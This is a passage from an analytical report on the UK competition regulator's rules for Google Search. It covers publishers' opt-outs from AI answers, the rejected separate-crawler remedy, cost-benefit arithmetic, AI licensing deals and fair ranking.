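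Withdrawing a page also solves only some of the problem. If an Overview garbles the Gazette's article and puts the paper's name beside the result, the Gazette can remove itself from the answer. But opting out can't get the Gazette the link it wants when an Overview uses its findings and credits a site that copied them.

The Fair Ranking Requirement does provide processes for feedback about ranking, so the CMA was not opposed to such channels in principle. Publishers can complain about attribution informally to Google, or to the CMA. Google's compliance reports must summarise the concerns others raised about its compliance, how it investigated them and what it concluded.

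## Separate crawlers, and the CMA's estimate of costs and benefits

The controls in the Publisher Requirement all apply to a copy that Googlebot has already made. The Gazette tells Google how it may not use the copy, and Google has to comply. Many publishers wanted a rule that would take effect earlier by requiring Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA accepted that this could be effective but rejected it, mainly because of the cost. It also had to show that the rule it chose was worth the cost, but the published numbers are less decisive than its conclusion.

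### How separate crawlers would work

In the version the CMA described in January, Google would run one crawler for search indexing, another for training and fine-tuning, and a third for grounding or summarising. Each would request pages under a different name, so the Gazette could allow the search crawler and block the other two.

The Gazette could block a separate training crawler in robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore that file. A firewall is stronger because it checks each request before it reaches the website and rejects those that match a rule. If the Gazette's firewall rejected the training crawler, the crawler couldn't fetch the pool article, regardless of Google's own settings. At present a firewall can't help, because rejecting Googlebot also removes the paper from search.

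The search crawler, however, would still copy the article, and Google could then pass that copy to its AI systems. The CMA therefore said that crawler separation would need further rules to stop Google from recombining data from the different crawlers or using search data for other purposes. The Gazette would still depend partly on what Google did with the article internally.

### The case for splitting Googlebot

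Cloudflare (2026) argued in detail for separate crawlers in its response to the consultation. It said that settings designed and run by Google leave publishers dependent on the company whose power the CMA wants to limit. With separate crawlers, Google would have to declare why it wanted a page, and publishers would no longer have to work out what each of Google's settings covered. They could also see from their own server records which crawler had visited and when.

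Cloudflare has a commercial interest here, since it sells a tool for blocking AI crawlers that would be more useful if it worked against Google's. But others made similar points. Guardian Media Group said that splitting the crawler would give publishers more real-time information and make each crawler's purpose clearer. OpenAttribution, which develops open-source tools for tracking how AI systems use content, argued in *CMA Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the practical costs of opting out weakened the CMA's approach.

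Supporters also said that separation was normal in the industry. In *Google's AI advantage*, an article on Cloudflare's blog, Palmieri and Hufnagel say that OpenAI and Anthropic run different crawlers for different purposes, and that Google itself has nearly 20 crawlers besides Googlebot. But Microsoft told the CMA that requiring separation would be disproportionate. Palmieri and Hufnagel say that Microsoft's Bingbot also collects content for both search and AI, so Microsoft may have worried about the precedent.

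Academic support for separation was more cautious than some reports suggested. Andriychuk, Podszun and colleagues (2026) wrote *Response to the CMA Consultation on Proposed Conduct Requirements* for SCiDA, a British and German research project on digital markets. They had attended the CMA's meeting with publishers in February, where several participants called separation the only effective solution. They reported this view but did not themselves call for separate crawlers. They broadly supported the CMA's approach and asked for measures of success and a formal review. The University of Exeter's press summary of the response, *Reforms to Google’s web search dominance could address a “fundamental asymmetry”*, went a little further and said that separation might be necessary.

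Cloudflare called the technical change straightforward because Google would mainly need to use distinct crawler names, such as "Googlebot-search" and "Googlebot-train", but that seems too simple. If Google fetched a page once and used the copy for both search and AI whenever the site allowed it, it would need an internal system for tracking permissions, much as it does now. For blocking an AI crawler to be enough to keep a page out of Google's AI systems, those systems must use only pages that the AI crawlers fetched. Google would then have to fetch and store many pages twice, and most of the cost comes from this duplication.

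### Why equal effectiveness mattered

The CMA must choose the least onerous of the equally effective options, so its finding that the two approaches would work about equally well was crucial. If separation had been clearly more effective, its higher cost would not have ruled it out at that stage. Cloudflare therefore put much of its effort into disputing the finding. By contrast, Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) called separation an "extreme structural remedy" that would offer no improvement on the proposed control.

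In June the CMA again described the two as "comparably effective". It did not accept that separate crawlers would do more to stop Google from misusing withheld content, because somebody would still have to monitor how Google used the search copy. It also thought publishers could make an informed choice without the extra records of each crawler's visits.

The CMA's point about monitoring is largely right. The Gazette cannot use a firewall to find out what happened to the copy it allowed Google to take for search. But separate crawlers would still have given publishers some evidence of their own, because a site that saw the grounding crawler ignore its instructions could have proved it. Under the chosen rule, publishers rely more on the CMA's checks. In January the CMA proposed an independent audit to show that the controls worked, partly because publishers distrusted Google. It dropped that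 requirement in June, which makes its claim that the chosen rule is equally effective somewhat harder to accept.

### Google's estimate of the cost

Google told the CMA that separate crawlers would cost it over £150 million a year. The CMA withheld the exact figure and published a range instead. The estimate covers building a second index with its own data systems and then running the extra crawler. The CMA spread these costs over five years and gave later ones less weight, discounting them by 3.5% a year, the Treasury's standard rate.

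Google also claimed large indirect costs. It expected to spend heavily on retraining its models to use only the AI crawlers' data, and said that diverting its engineers would put it at a disadvantage to other AI assistants. It estimated the costs to websites and the companies that host them at hundreds of millions of pounds a year, including a "chilling effect" on innovation. Google cautioned that all its estimates were only rough indications. The CMA decided that the direct costs were enough to settle the comparison of costs and benefits, and did not examine the indirect estimates in detail.

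To test whether the direct estimate was plausible, the CMA roughly calculated how much electricity Google would use for extra crawling. It took the electricity use of Common Crawl, a non-profit that crawls the web and publishes the results, and scaled it up to the size of Google's operation. The result was 0.15 terawatt-hours a year, about 0.5% of Google's total electricity use, at a cost of £30 million to £45 million.

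That calculation is fragile because it assumes that Google's crawling uses energy about as efficiently as a far smaller organisation's, and it applies British commercial electricity prices to a worldwide operation. The published workings also appear to contain a misprint. They give the carbon intensity of American electricity as 30 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, but the CMA's result requires about 0.38. The calculation supports the claim that duplicate crawling would cost Google a substantial sum, but it can't confirm the £150 million figure.

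### Checking the cost to websites

Crawling also costs websites money, since most pay to send their pages across the internet. The CMA estimated that separate crawlers would add at least £25 million to £50 million a year to websites' data transfer costs. It published enough of its method for readers to reconstruct the lower figure.

The CMA assumed that Google's AI crawling would add 30% to Googlebot's activity, because OpenAI's crawlers operated at about 30% of Googlebot's scale in July 2025. Google says its search index contains over 100 million gigabytes. The CMA used the price of sending data from Google's own cloud service, $0.12 a gigabyte, and assumed that the extra crawling would begin in the second year. It did not state an exchange rate, so the table uses $1.28 to the pound, roughly the average for 2024.

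| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 30% of 100 million gigabytes | 30 million gigabytes a month |
| Multiply by 12 months | 360 million gigabytes a year |
| Multiply by $0.12 | $43.2 million a year |
| Convert to pounds | £33.8 million a year |
| Add up years two to five, discounted at 3.5% | about £124 million |
| Divide by five years | about £25 million a year |

The CMA's £50 million figure follows from its assumption that Google would fetch twice as much data. It assumed this because some research suggests that Google revisits pages more often.

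The CMA's explanation is confusing, though, because it uses 30% both for the increase in crawling and for the share of the index that Google fetches each month. The result makes sense only if Googlebot fetches the equivalent of the whole index every month and separation adds another 30%. If Google fetched 30% of the index a month and separation added 30% to that, the cost would be about £7.5 million.

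The price is also uncertain. The $0.12 is a list price for small quantities. Large customers often pay less, and many small sites pay a fixed monthly fee that extra crawling would not change. But the estimate leaves out the computing cost of answering each request. Google said separation could double the crawling load on sites that wanted to appear in both search and AI answers. If the load doubled everywhere, the same method would give about £83 million.

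Cloudflare argued that the crawling load on websites might even fall, because sites could block the AI crawlers. But the CMA had data showing that Googlebot's activity in November 2024 and July 2025 was broadly the same as before AI Overviews became widespread. If AI Overviews have added little crawling so far, blocking a separate AI crawler would reduce today's load only slightly.

Any one site would pay very little. If the Gazette's pages came to 50 gigabytes, the extra crawling would transfer 15 gigabytes a month and cost the paper $1.80. Two publishers told the CMA that separation would not noticeably increase the load on their servers. The CMA replied that small amounts add up across an index of hundreds of billions of pages. But most of those pages belong to sites outside the UK, so British websites would bear only part of the £25 million to £50 million.

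These figures are imprecise, but the CMA's ranking of the two options is probably right. Google could build a new setting mostly within its existing systems, and had been considering finer controls since at least April 2024, according to an internal document published by the US Department of Justice. A second crawler with its own index would have been a much larger project.

### The cost of the chosen rule

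The CMA put the direct cost of its own proposal at up to £40 million a year. Google estimated that the duties on information and source links would cost up to £3.5 million a year, which the CMA thought was probably too high. For example, Google had included the cost of identifying British publishers, which it could avoid by providing the same information worldwide.

Nearly all of the £40 million must therefore be the initial cost of building the control for AI answers in Search. Google had said only that the control would cost less than separate crawlers. The CMA expected the true figure to be substantially lower than its upper limit but used the limit to be cautious. It did not know what the control would cost to run, so it assumed a cost similar to that of the information duties.

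Publishers would also have some costs, such as staff time for managing the controls. The CMA treated these as limiting the benefits, because publishers can avoid them by not using the controls.

### What publishers might gain

The CMA estimated that the rule could be worth £6 million to £17 million a year to UK web publishers. It expected them to earn more by withholding their most valuable articles, using the new data to plan their coverage, and bargaining with Google from a stronger position. To produce the estimate, it calculated publishers' total digital revenue and assumed that the rule would support 0.2% of it, rather than estimating each of these effects.

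The lower revenue figure, £3.5 billion, is based on an older CMA estimate of spending on open display advertising, meaning banners and similar adverts that appear across many websites. In today's prices this spending is about £2.6 billion, of which publishers receive roughly 65%, or £1.7 billion. The CMA doubled that, assuming publishers earn as much again from other sources, such as subscriptions.

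The CMA based the higher figure, £9 billion, on the £592 million that UK news publishers earned from digital advertising in 2023. It doubled this too, then scaled it up from news to the whole web. People spend 77 minutes a day online outside the largest platforms, about 10 of them on news, so the CMA treated news as 13% of the total. This assumes that a recipe site, for example, earns about as much per minute of visitors' time as a newspaper's site.

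A 0.2% share of these totals is £7 million to £18 million, which discounting reduces to the published range. The CMA called the calculation illustrative, and the 0.2% is an assumption rather than a forecast of what publishers would earn. To check whether the assumption was reasonable, the CMA converted it into visits from Google. Google Search supplies about 28% of news publishers' traffic, so if revenue follows traffic, 0.2% more revenue would require about 0.7% more visits from Google. The CMA compared this increase with the clicks lost to AI Overviews, but withheld the figures.

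Agarwal and Sen's experiment allows a rough public version of that comparison. Their results imply that Overviews reduce clicks across all searches by about 16%, so publishers would need to win back roughly one in every 25 lost clicks. That does not seem impossible, but opting out might not achieve it, because the Overview often still appears. Publishers might make more money from bargaining with Google than from extra traffic, but the CMA did not include payments from Google in this estimate.

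Google objected that 13 news publishers were a poor guide to the whole web, and that it supplied only a modest share of news traffic. It cited Ofcom research in which search engines, social media and similar services together accounted for 29% of the time people spent on news. That research measured time rather than visits to publishers' sites, so it does not directly contradict the CMA's figure. But Google's point about the small sample is fair. If the true share of traffic from Search were 14% rather than 28%, the percentage increase in visits from Google needed to raise publishers' revenue by 0.2% would double.

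Treating revenue as a benefit is also a problem. If a reader visits the Gazette instead of a rival newspaper, the Gazette gains revenue that the rival loses. If Google pays the Gazette for an article, the money moves from one company to another. Society gains only if the revenue supports something worthwhile that would not otherwise exist, such as another reporter's work.

### What readers might gain

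The larger part of the quantified benefit, £26 million to £94 million a year, is the value of web content to its readers. Economists call this consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. For instance, someone who would pay £5 a month for the Gazette's free website gets a surplus of £5 a month.

The CMA started with an academic estimate, based on behaviour in 2011, that online content was worth between £33 billion and £121 billion a year to UK consumers. It kept only 29% of that value, to match the share of time people spend outside the 12 largest platforms. This left roughly £10 billion to £35 billion, or about £14 billion to £52 billion after adjusting for inflation. The CMA again assumed that the rule would support 0.2% of the total, then discounted the result.

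The second use of 0.2% is harder to defend than the first. A publisher whose revenue rises by 0.2% does not necessarily produce 0.2% more content, and the content it would otherwise have cut is probably worth less to readers than its average article. If one site with advice on frozen pipes closed, most people would find another. Losing the only newspaper that reports on Thornbeck council might matter far more than its readership suggests, but an average across the whole web doesn't capture that.

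### Comparing the two sides

The two benefits total £32 million to £111 million a year, against costs of up to £40 million. The CMA noted that its cost estimate fell near the lower end of the range of benefits.

The comparison slightly favours the rule, because the CMA averaged benefits over the four years in which it expected them, but costs over five. The CMA acknowledged this in a footnote and said the cost would still fall below the midpoint of the benefits if it averaged both over five years. The table shows that adjustment and the effect of changing the assumed 0.2%.

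| Share supported by the rule | Publisher revenue | Consumer value | Total, CMA's method | Total averaged over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £3–9 million | £13–47 million | £16–56 million | £13–44 million |
| 0.2% (CMA) | £6–17 million | £26–94 million | £32–111 million | £26–89 million |
| 0.4% | £12–34 million | £52–188 million | £64–222 million | £51–178 million |

The highest estimate of the publisher revenue the rule would support, £17 million, is less than half the £40 million upper limit on costs. Averaged over five years, the rule would have to support between 0.6% and 1.7% of publishers' revenue to reach £40 million from revenue alone. If value to readers is included, the necessary share falls to between 0.09% and 0.31%. The CMA's figure of 0.2% is within that range, so whether the measured benefits exceed the maximum cost depends on which valuation of web content is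 right.

The CMA did not base its decision on these totals. It argued that the cost figure was an upper limit and that the benefit figure left out much that the CMA couldn't measure. People who never read a newspaper still benefit from a better-informed public, and reliable health information can save the health service money. Readers may also trust AI answers more if they can check the sources. These gains could well be larger than the measured ones, but the CMA gave no way to estimate how much the rule would increase them.

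That is a legitimate way to make a decision, since the law does not require precise figures. If the real cost of the control is far below £40 million, as seems likely, a small improvement in the supply of web content would justify it. The rule's benefits could plausibly exceed its costs, but the estimate depends too heavily on the 0.2% figure to establish that they will.

### The risk of poorer AI answers

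Readers could be worse off if many good sites opt out. An AI Overview on a medical question would be less useful if hospitals and medical charities had withdrawn their pages and Google had to rely on weaker sources. People might then spend longer searching, or believe something false. The International Center for Law & Economics warned that the CMA's measures could harm product quality and innovation in an effort to change how companies compete.

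The CMA considered the risk small. Google's index is so large that Google can usually replace a page its owner has withdrawn, and it can afford deals with publishers it cannot replace. Google had not identified any particular drawback for users from a control limited to grounding and display. If payments to publishers raised prices for consumers, the CMA expected the benefits of better content to outweigh the increase.

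Still, the CMA calculated that even a few extra seconds on each affected search could cost users millions of pounds a year. It took some account of this risk in its conclusion but did not add it to the £40 million.

The CMA's reassurance is also in tension with its case for the benefits. If Google can easily replace the Gazette's article, readers lose little when the paper opts out, but the paper gains little bargaining power. The paper has more power if Google can't replace the article, but then the AI answer gets worse. A deal could resolve this, because the Gazette would be paid and readers would keep the better answer. Without a deal, readers would still find the article in the ordinary results, so they would lose some convenience but not the information.

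### Effects on rival AI developers

The CMA expected the rule to help companies that compete with Google in AI, and ultimately their users. Several AI firms told the CMA that Google's access to web pages was an unfair advantage. That access lowers Google's development costs. Google can also show new AI features to people who already use Google Search, whereas a rival has to persuade them to try something new.

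Cloudflare reported that in December 2025 and January 2026, Googlebot reached about 1.7 times as many different pages on the company's network as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 1.8 times as many as OpenAI's GPTBot and 167 times as many as PerplexityBot. Among websites using Cloudflare's blocking tool, the number that blocked popular AI crawlers such as GPTBot was nearly seven times the number that blocked Googlebot and Bingbot, according to Palmieri and Hufnagel.

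The figures on blocking support the CMA's explanation of why publishers allow Google's crawler. The figures on reach are more ambiguous, because a crawler's reach also depends on how much its owner wants to collect. Googlebot reached over three times as many pages as Bingbot, which also serves a search engine. GPTBot also reached more pages than Bingbot, even though more sites block AI crawlers.

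The Publisher Requirement can only make Google do without content, or pay for it, when a publisher refuses to let Google use it. It doesn't give rivals access to new content. If most publishers don't use the controls, Google keeps its advantage. The CMA argued that even a small improvement in competition would matter because so many people use search and AI assistants. It also cited the enormous sums companies were investing in AI, which show that the industry is large but not how much this rule would change it.

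Separate crawlers might have helped rivals more. A website that already blocks GPTBot could have added Google's AI crawlers to the same firewall rule, instead of finding and maintaining separate Google settings. More sites would probably have blocked Google's AI crawlers. Google would then have faced terms closer to its competitors', but the quality of its AI answers would have been at greater risk.

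### What changed in the final decision

By June the CMA had added fine-tuning to the rule. It judged that this would raise the cost only modestly and do more to preserve good content, so it concluded that the change made the rule more proportionate.

Limiting the rule to AI output shown to people in the UK made little difference to the estimates. The original estimate of benefits already covered only content shown to UK users, and the CMA found that UK publishers earn most of their revenue in the UK. Even the Guardian, which has a large international audience, gets only 38% of its revenue from overseas. Dropping the independent audit was likely to reduce Google's costs.

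The CMA did not publish a new total for either costs or benefits. It still described the benefits as "potentially very large" but accepted that it could not state them precisely. Some respondents thought it had underestimated them by leaving out businesses that depend on the web but earn no revenue from publishing. Google thought the CMA's figures on search traffic had led it to overestimate them. The CMA replied that any such error would be smaller than the benefits it had not measured, so it saw no need for more evidence. That answer is unsatisfying because nobody can check the size of benefits the CMA has not estimated.

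The CMA also cited Google's announcement in March that it was developing an opt-out for AI features in Search as a sign that the control would not be very onerous. But if Google would have released a similar control anyway, less of the benefit, as well as less of the cost, is due to the rule. The CMA had anticipated this objection in January, when it said that a voluntary control would not solve the problem of trust without a means of making Google comply.

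The CMA held to its view that separate crawlers would cost materially more. It rejected the comparison with Google's other crawlers because those operate on a much smaller scale. In May 2025 Googlebot made about half of all crawler requests on the web, while Google's image crawler made 3.3% and its remaining crawlers together made 4.3%. Some respondents said that Google could share more equipment between crawlers than the CMA had assumed. The CMA answered that Google would still have to pay for crawling the same pages twice.

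The News Media Association had asked the CMA to commit to moving quickly to stronger remedies, including structural ones, if the settings failed to give publishers a real choice. Cloudflare wanted a similar commitment that named separate crawlers. The CMA did not commit to this, but said it would keep the rule under review and, if needed, work on further measures to secure "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers.

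## Bargaining power, payment and copyright

The Publisher Requirement does not oblige Google to pay for publishers' content. The CMA still expects the requirement to improve publishers' bargaining position, because a publisher that can refuse to let Google use its content can ask for payment in return for permission. This argument is strong for exclusive stories but much weaker for news that several outlets report, and the deals Google has been offering may weaken it further.

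### When Google has a reason to pay

A negotiator's strength depends on what each side would have if the talks failed. Suppose the Gazette earns £80,000 a year from readers who arrive through Google (all the sums in this example are invented). If it had blocked Googlebot to stay out of AI answers, it would have lost all of that income. The paper could not afford to do this, so Google had little reason to pay it not to.

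Under the new rule, the Gazette can leave AI answers and keep its ordinary listings. If leaving would cost it £10,000 a year in lost links, its threat to leave is more believable than before but still weak, because carrying it out would leave the paper worse off. Google has a clear reason to pay only if the publisher would be better off leaving than staying unpaid, and if Google would lose something when the publisher left.

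The investigation into the pool roof meets both conditions until another site has the story, but an ordinary report of a council meeting probably meets neither if another paper also sent a reporter.

This is one reason the CMA insisted on control by folder and page. Many sites could withdraw only some of their articles. The CMA thought finer control would let more sites use the opt-out, which would give Google a stronger incentive to make sure publishers benefit from its AI.

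### Why both newspapers stay

Suppose a rival, the Thornbeck Courier, covers the same council, and Google has no other source of Thornbeck news. The table shows what the Gazette would earn in a year, first without payments and then if Google paid £15,000 to each paper that stayed in its AI answers. The Courier faces the same choice with the same invented figures.

| What the papers do | Gazette's income, no payment | Gazette's income, £15,000 for staying |
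|---|---|---|
| Both stay | £80,000 | £95,000 |
| Gazette leaves, Courier stays | £70,000 | £70,000 |
| Gazette stays, Courier leaves | £90,000 | £105,000 |
| Both leave | £100,000 | £100,000 |

Each paper earns £100,000 if both leave, because Google then has nothing to summarise and more readers click. But without payments, the Gazette does better by staying if it expects the Courier to stay (£80,000 against £70,000), and better by leaving if it expects the Courier to leave (£100,000 against £90,000). The papers stay only because neither trusts the other to leave, so a firm promise would be enough for both to leave.

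Google's payment makes such a promise hard to keep. If Google offers £15,000, the Gazette earns more by staying, whatever the Courier does. The same is true of the Courier, so both stay and earn £95,000 each, which is £5,000 less than if both had left. On these figures, any payment between £10,000 and £20,000 has this effect. Above £20,000, both papers earn more by staying than they would if both left.

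Economists call this second situation a prisoner's dilemma. *The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026), a Press Gazette article, quotes an unnamed adviser to major publishers who made the same comparison about Google's AI deals. The adviser said that if a publisher opts out and a competitor has signed, the competitor gets both the cash and the small amount of traffic.

Coordination is harder in real markets than in Thornbeck. Google would lose a national story only if the BBC, the newspapers, the news agencies and many foreign sites all opted out together. The CMA extended the control to publishers everywhere, partly so that a paper that opts out would not lose readers to rivals that couldn't opt out. Rivals can still choose to stay, however, and an agreement among competing newspapers to boycott Google might break competition law.

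Publishers are trying less drastic forms of cooperation. SPUR, a coalition of more than 30 news publishers that began in the UK, aims to make licensing easier, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Tobitt reported in July that SPUR had proposed a standard format for AI companies to report how they use publishers' content. The proposal could help members price their content, but it does not commit them to withdrawing that content.

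### Consent and compulsory payment

Several respondents to the consultation said that Google should need explicit, opt-in consent to use their content in generative AI. One was DMG Media, whose response, *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services*, supported the CMA's work in general. Others argued that publishers had only ever agreed to let Google crawl their pages to display and link to them in search results.

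In the first column of the table, both papers staying and both papers leaving are stable outcomes, so the default can decide which one occurs. Under an opt-out, the papers start inside and have to coordinate to leave, whereas under an opt-in they would start outside and neither would gain by joining alone unless Google paid. An opt-in would also remove the many sites whose owners never look at their settings, though some of those owners, like the plumber, would be happy to appear. An opt-in would not solve the problem in the second column, because a modest payment would still bring both papers in.

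The News Media Association focused on what publishers could sell, so it wanted separate controls for training, fine-tuning and grounding. In complaining about free-riding, Google treats the traffic from grounded answers as compensation for training. That could be fair if the traffic were large, but Google could also offer to pay for training separately, or decline to ground its answers on pages it isn't allowed to train on. The CMA left training and grounding bundled outside Search, so a publisher negotiating over Gemini has to sell both or neither.

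The Professional Publishers Association (PPA), a British trade body, saw an opt-out as a necessary safeguard that left the question of payment open. In *CMA publishes Conduct Requirements for Google*, its response to the January draft, the PPA warned that the commercial imbalance would remain without a clear licensing model. When the CMA made its decision in June, the PPA welcomed the added controls over fine-tuning and individual pages, and called for "a fair opportunity to negotiate" when publishers' content creates value for others.

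According to the CMA's summary of their consultation response, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued that an opt-out would be ineffective and that the UK should adopt a mandatory licensing scheme. They were among those who warned that publishers may feel unable to leave AI Overviews because they are so prominent.

Mandatory licensing would avoid the dilemma in the table, because Google would have to pay whether or not publishers could act together. But someone would have to set the price and decide who qualifies, which would be difficult under a rule that counts every website as a publisher. A scheme limited to news would be simpler, but it would exclude the recipe sites and reviewers whose work Google's AI also uses.

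The International Center for Law and Economics objected that even the opt-out imposes heavier duties on Google than on its AI rivals. That is true, but publishers can already block a rival's crawler without losing their place in Google. The objection is stronger where rivals ignore such blocks, because the Publisher Requirement gives newspapers no new rights against them. One publisher told Ponsford that Google was at least talking to publishers, while other AI companies took content without asking.

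### The decision on fair terms

In its roadmap for search, the CMA (2025) recognised that Google's bargaining position could affect whether publishers got fair terms, including fair payment. It put the issue in "Category 2", behind its early priorities. In *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026), a blog post published with the January proposals, the CMA said it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to act on fair and reasonable terms.

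The press regulator Impress and the Independent Media Association, which represents independent outlets, called the delay "not only disappointing but dangerous". DMG Media and the consumer group Which? (2026) also asked the CMA to speed up this work. One argument for waiting is that the CMA must show that a rule is no more onerous than necessary, and it cannot know whether the opt-out is enough until publishers have used it. But the main controls became compulsory only in December 2026, so publishers could wait a long time for a decision on payment unless the CMA acts early.

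The issue became more urgent on 19 May 2026, when Google announced updates to the AI features in Search and further integration of AI, including agents. The CMA said these changes "could fundamentally change how search results are presented" to people in the UK. The Publisher Requirement covers them, so a publisher can still refuse and keep its place in the ordinary results. But if agents and AI answers take over more of the page, that place is worth less, and the publisher loses more by refusing. In the Thornbeck example, the Gazette's income if it left alone might fall from £70,000 to £50,000, and Google could keep the Gazette for a smaller payment.

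Two weeks after Google's announcement, the CMA promised to bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers if needed. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in a letter of 13 July that if the rule did not secure a fair exchange, the CMA was ready to take further measures, "including work on payment for content if needed". The CMA had not committed to a date or said how low payments would have to be before it stepped in.

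### The deals Google is offering

Google was already paying some publishers to supply content to Google News through News Showcase, which it launched in 2020. Ponsford reported that national newspapers and larger regional groups in the UK were getting £1 million or more a year from the scheme, and that many in the industry saw it mainly as a way for Google to buy goodwill and avoid regulation.

In December 2025, before the CMA published its draft rule, Google announced a newer pilot programme for news and AI. Press Gazette listed the Guardian, Der Spiegel and the Washington Post among the first partners. Google said it was paying for "extended display rights" and for delivery methods such as a direct data feed. MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) said that by late June 2026 Google was reportedly seeking broader permissions, including the right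 to train its models. Brooker's *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* (2026) reported the same month that Google was exploring new kinds of AI partnership.

Ponsford's August account of the British deals is the fullest, though much of it relies on unnamed sources. Google was offering most major UK news publishers confidential, take-it-or-leave-it two-year contracts covering training, grounding and AI Mode. The contracts reportedly included a promise not to sue. The Guardian and the Financial Times had signed for single-figure millions of pounds a year. One large publisher that planned to sign said it could leave with 90 days' notice. Google told Ponsford that more than 200 publications worldwide had joined the programme and that it was still renewing Showcase agreements.

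In October Reach, which owns the Daily Mirror and many regional papers, joined them. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* that the agreement gives Google enhanced rights to Reach's news in both countries and supports experiments with AI. Reach matters to the collective problem because it could withdraw a large share of local coverage in a single decision, which a paper like the Gazette could never do.

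Smaller sites have a different scheme. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) described an "AI contribution pilot" that pays when a site's content contributes significantly to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Google had approached at least dozens of publishers, many of them outside news. Participants see a monthly sum in Search Console, but Google does not explain in detail how it calculated the sum. They can leave at any time. If the Gazette joined and saw £40 for October, it could not tell which articles had earned the money or whether £40 was a fair price.

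Google told the CMA that it could not easily tell which pages had contributed significantly to an answer, but under the pilot it now pays publishers on a similar basis. This suggests that Google can measure contributions well enough to put a price on them. The two positions can still be reconciled, because a rough estimate may be good enough for a monthly payment but too unreliable for deciding which links to show.

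### What the deals say about bargaining power

The CMA plans to treat deals between Google and publishers as possible evidence that Google has more reason to pay. That evidence will be hard to interpret. Google's pilot began before the rule existed, although the CMA had already signalled that it might act. A source close to Google told Ponsford that the company was "renting peace" and that the payments would eventually stop. If the source is right, Google is paying to avoid lawsuits and regulation, and the opt-out may have done little to increase the payments.

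Publishers have some legal leverage. Tobitt (2026) reported in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled a lawsuit against OpenAI by signing a commercial deal. A publisher that accepts a no-sue clause gives up this leverage while the clause lasts.

The deals may also discourage publishers from using the opt-out. Tobitt reports that Google has threatened to exclude from its pilot deals any publisher that leaves AI Overviews. This is probably lawful, since the rule allows such deals and a company that buys AI rights can hardly be expected to pay a publisher that withholds them. It would be more serious if Google cancelled an existing Showcase payment because a publisher had opted out. Jason Kint, who heads Digital Content Next, an American trade body for online publishers, told Ponsford that a publisher that lost its Showcase income would probably have to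 lay off journalists.

A better test of bargaining power would be whether publishers that can credibly threaten to leave get better terms than those that can't, and whether payments rise once the controls are fully working. The CMA can check this by demanding the contracts, but outsiders can't because the terms are secret. Secrecy also makes the collective problem worse, since publishers can't find out what terms others have accepted.

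### Lessons from Australia and the EU

Australia has the most direct experience of making platforms pay for news. Its 2021 bargaining code allowed the government to designate a platform, which would then have to negotiate with publishers and, if talks failed, accept an arbitrator's choice between the two sides' offers. Google and Facebook signed deals before the government had designated either of them, so the threat of compulsory payment seems to have been enough. Ponsford wrote that Google's Showcase payments were most generous in Australia, where it faced the toughest legislators. But deals made under threat may not last, and in 2024 Facebook's owner, Meta, said it would not renew its Australian agreements.

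The CMA's promise of further measures is a similar threat to Australia's arbitration, but a weaker one. Australia's arbitration was ready to use once the government designated a platform, whereas the CMA's final offer mechanism would first need a new rule on payment and a breach by Google.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers the right to refuse use of their articles or charge for it. Davies and Cohen told the CMA that unequal bargaining power between publishers and Google had undermined this right. Google responded to the directive in France by saying it would stop showing extracts from publishers' articles unless they let it do so for free. Most publishers agreed rather than lose readers. France's competition authority then ordered Google to negotiate, and in 2021 fined it €500 million for failing to comply properly.

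Under the Publisher Requirement, Google must keep showing a publisher's ordinary snippet when the publisher opts out of AI answers, which avoids the problem French publishers faced. The French case still suggests that a right to refuse may be ineffective without a duty to negotiate, which the UK has not imposed.

The European Commission has also been investigating, since December 2025, whether Google broke competition law by using online content for AI. One of its concerns was that Google might be using publishers' work without appropriate payment. Unlike the CMA, the Commission has to prove that Google broke the law, which can take years. But its case addresses payment directly, and a finding against Google could strengthen British publishers' demands. The CMA has said it will take account of developments abroad when it reviews its own rule.

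### UK copyright policy

The government has not settled how copyright should apply to AI. In December 2024 it consulted on letting developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner had opted out. Many writers, musicians and publishers opposed the idea, and in March 2026 ministers said they no longer had a preferred option. In June the CMA described the work on creators' control over their material as separate and ongoing. Until Parliament changes the law, the Publisher Requirement operates alongside existing copyright rules.

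Google told the CMA that parts of the requirement could interfere with this work, for example if it had to publish exhaustive information about training before the government had decided what other developers should disclose. In its *Response to Consultation*, CCIA, a trade association for technology and communications firms, made a similar objection to separate controls for training and grounding outside Search. The CMA replied that its rule does not depend on copyright policy, but promised to keep the rule under review so that the two do not produce inconsistent results.

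Copyright belongs to the owner of the work and applies to every AI developer. But UK copyright law mainly covers copying done in the UK, so it may not apply to a model trained in another country. The Publisher Requirement binds only Google, but it applies wherever Google trains the model, as long as people in the UK see the output. It also lets the website, not the owner of the work, decide whether to opt out. A freelance photographer whose picture appears in the Gazette has no access to the paper's Search Console, so they must either rely on copyright or persuade the paper to opt out.

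A stricter copyright law could therefore help publishers against companies such as OpenAI, which the CMA's rule does not cover. If it required permission for training, for instance, those companies might have to license articles they now use for free. It would help the Gazette less against the Courier, because copyright protects the way the Gazette wrote its report on the pool, but anyone may repeat the fact that the pool will close on 31 March.

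## Fair and explained ranking of search results

A publisher that opts out of Google's AI answers still depends on its ranking in the ordinary results, as does any business that finds customers through search. Google ranks results using systems that outsiders cannot inspect and that it changes often. According to the CMA, it made more than 4,500 changes to Search in 2023.

The Fair Ranking Requirement is the CMA's response. Google must comply with it from 17 December 2026, six months after the CMA imposed it.

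### Why businesses wanted a rule

Businesses told the CMA that ranking changes were costly because Google gave too little warning or explanation. A specialised search firm (one that covers a single field, such as flights) said a complex update could take 500 to 1,000 hours or more of staff time. One publisher spent about £100,000 a year on outside tools to work out how Google ranks pages.

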